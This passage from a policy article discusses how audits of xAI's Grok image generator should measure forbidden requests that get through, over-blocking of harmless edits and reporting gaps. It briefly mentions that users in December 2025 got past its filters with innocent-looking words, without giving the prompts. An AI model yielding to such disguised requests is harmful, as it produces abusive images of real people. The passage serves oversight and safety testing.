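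The commitments also don't specify who chooses the auditor, which requests to test or what failure rate would be acceptable. An audit could therefore report a percentage without a total, as X Corp. did when it said it had halved violations. The Commissioner can't order the companies to produce something better and would have to go to court.

A useful audit would report, for each version of Grok, how many forbidden requests were tested and how many got through. It should test innocent-looking words like the ones users relied on in December 2025, and break down the failures by the gender and apparent age of the people depicted. It should also test harmless clothing edits, such as changing the colour of a coat, to see whether the new filters block too much. The quarterly reports should give the number of pictures checked alongside each count of violations. Otherwise the companies could report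 fewer violations only because they had checked fewer pictures.

A yearly audit can also go out of date within weeks. xAI was offering Grok Imagine Image 2.0 by October 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. OpenAI released three versions of its image generator between April and November. A company could rerun a secret set of paired requests before each release, and the yearly auditor could then check that the company had reported every result.
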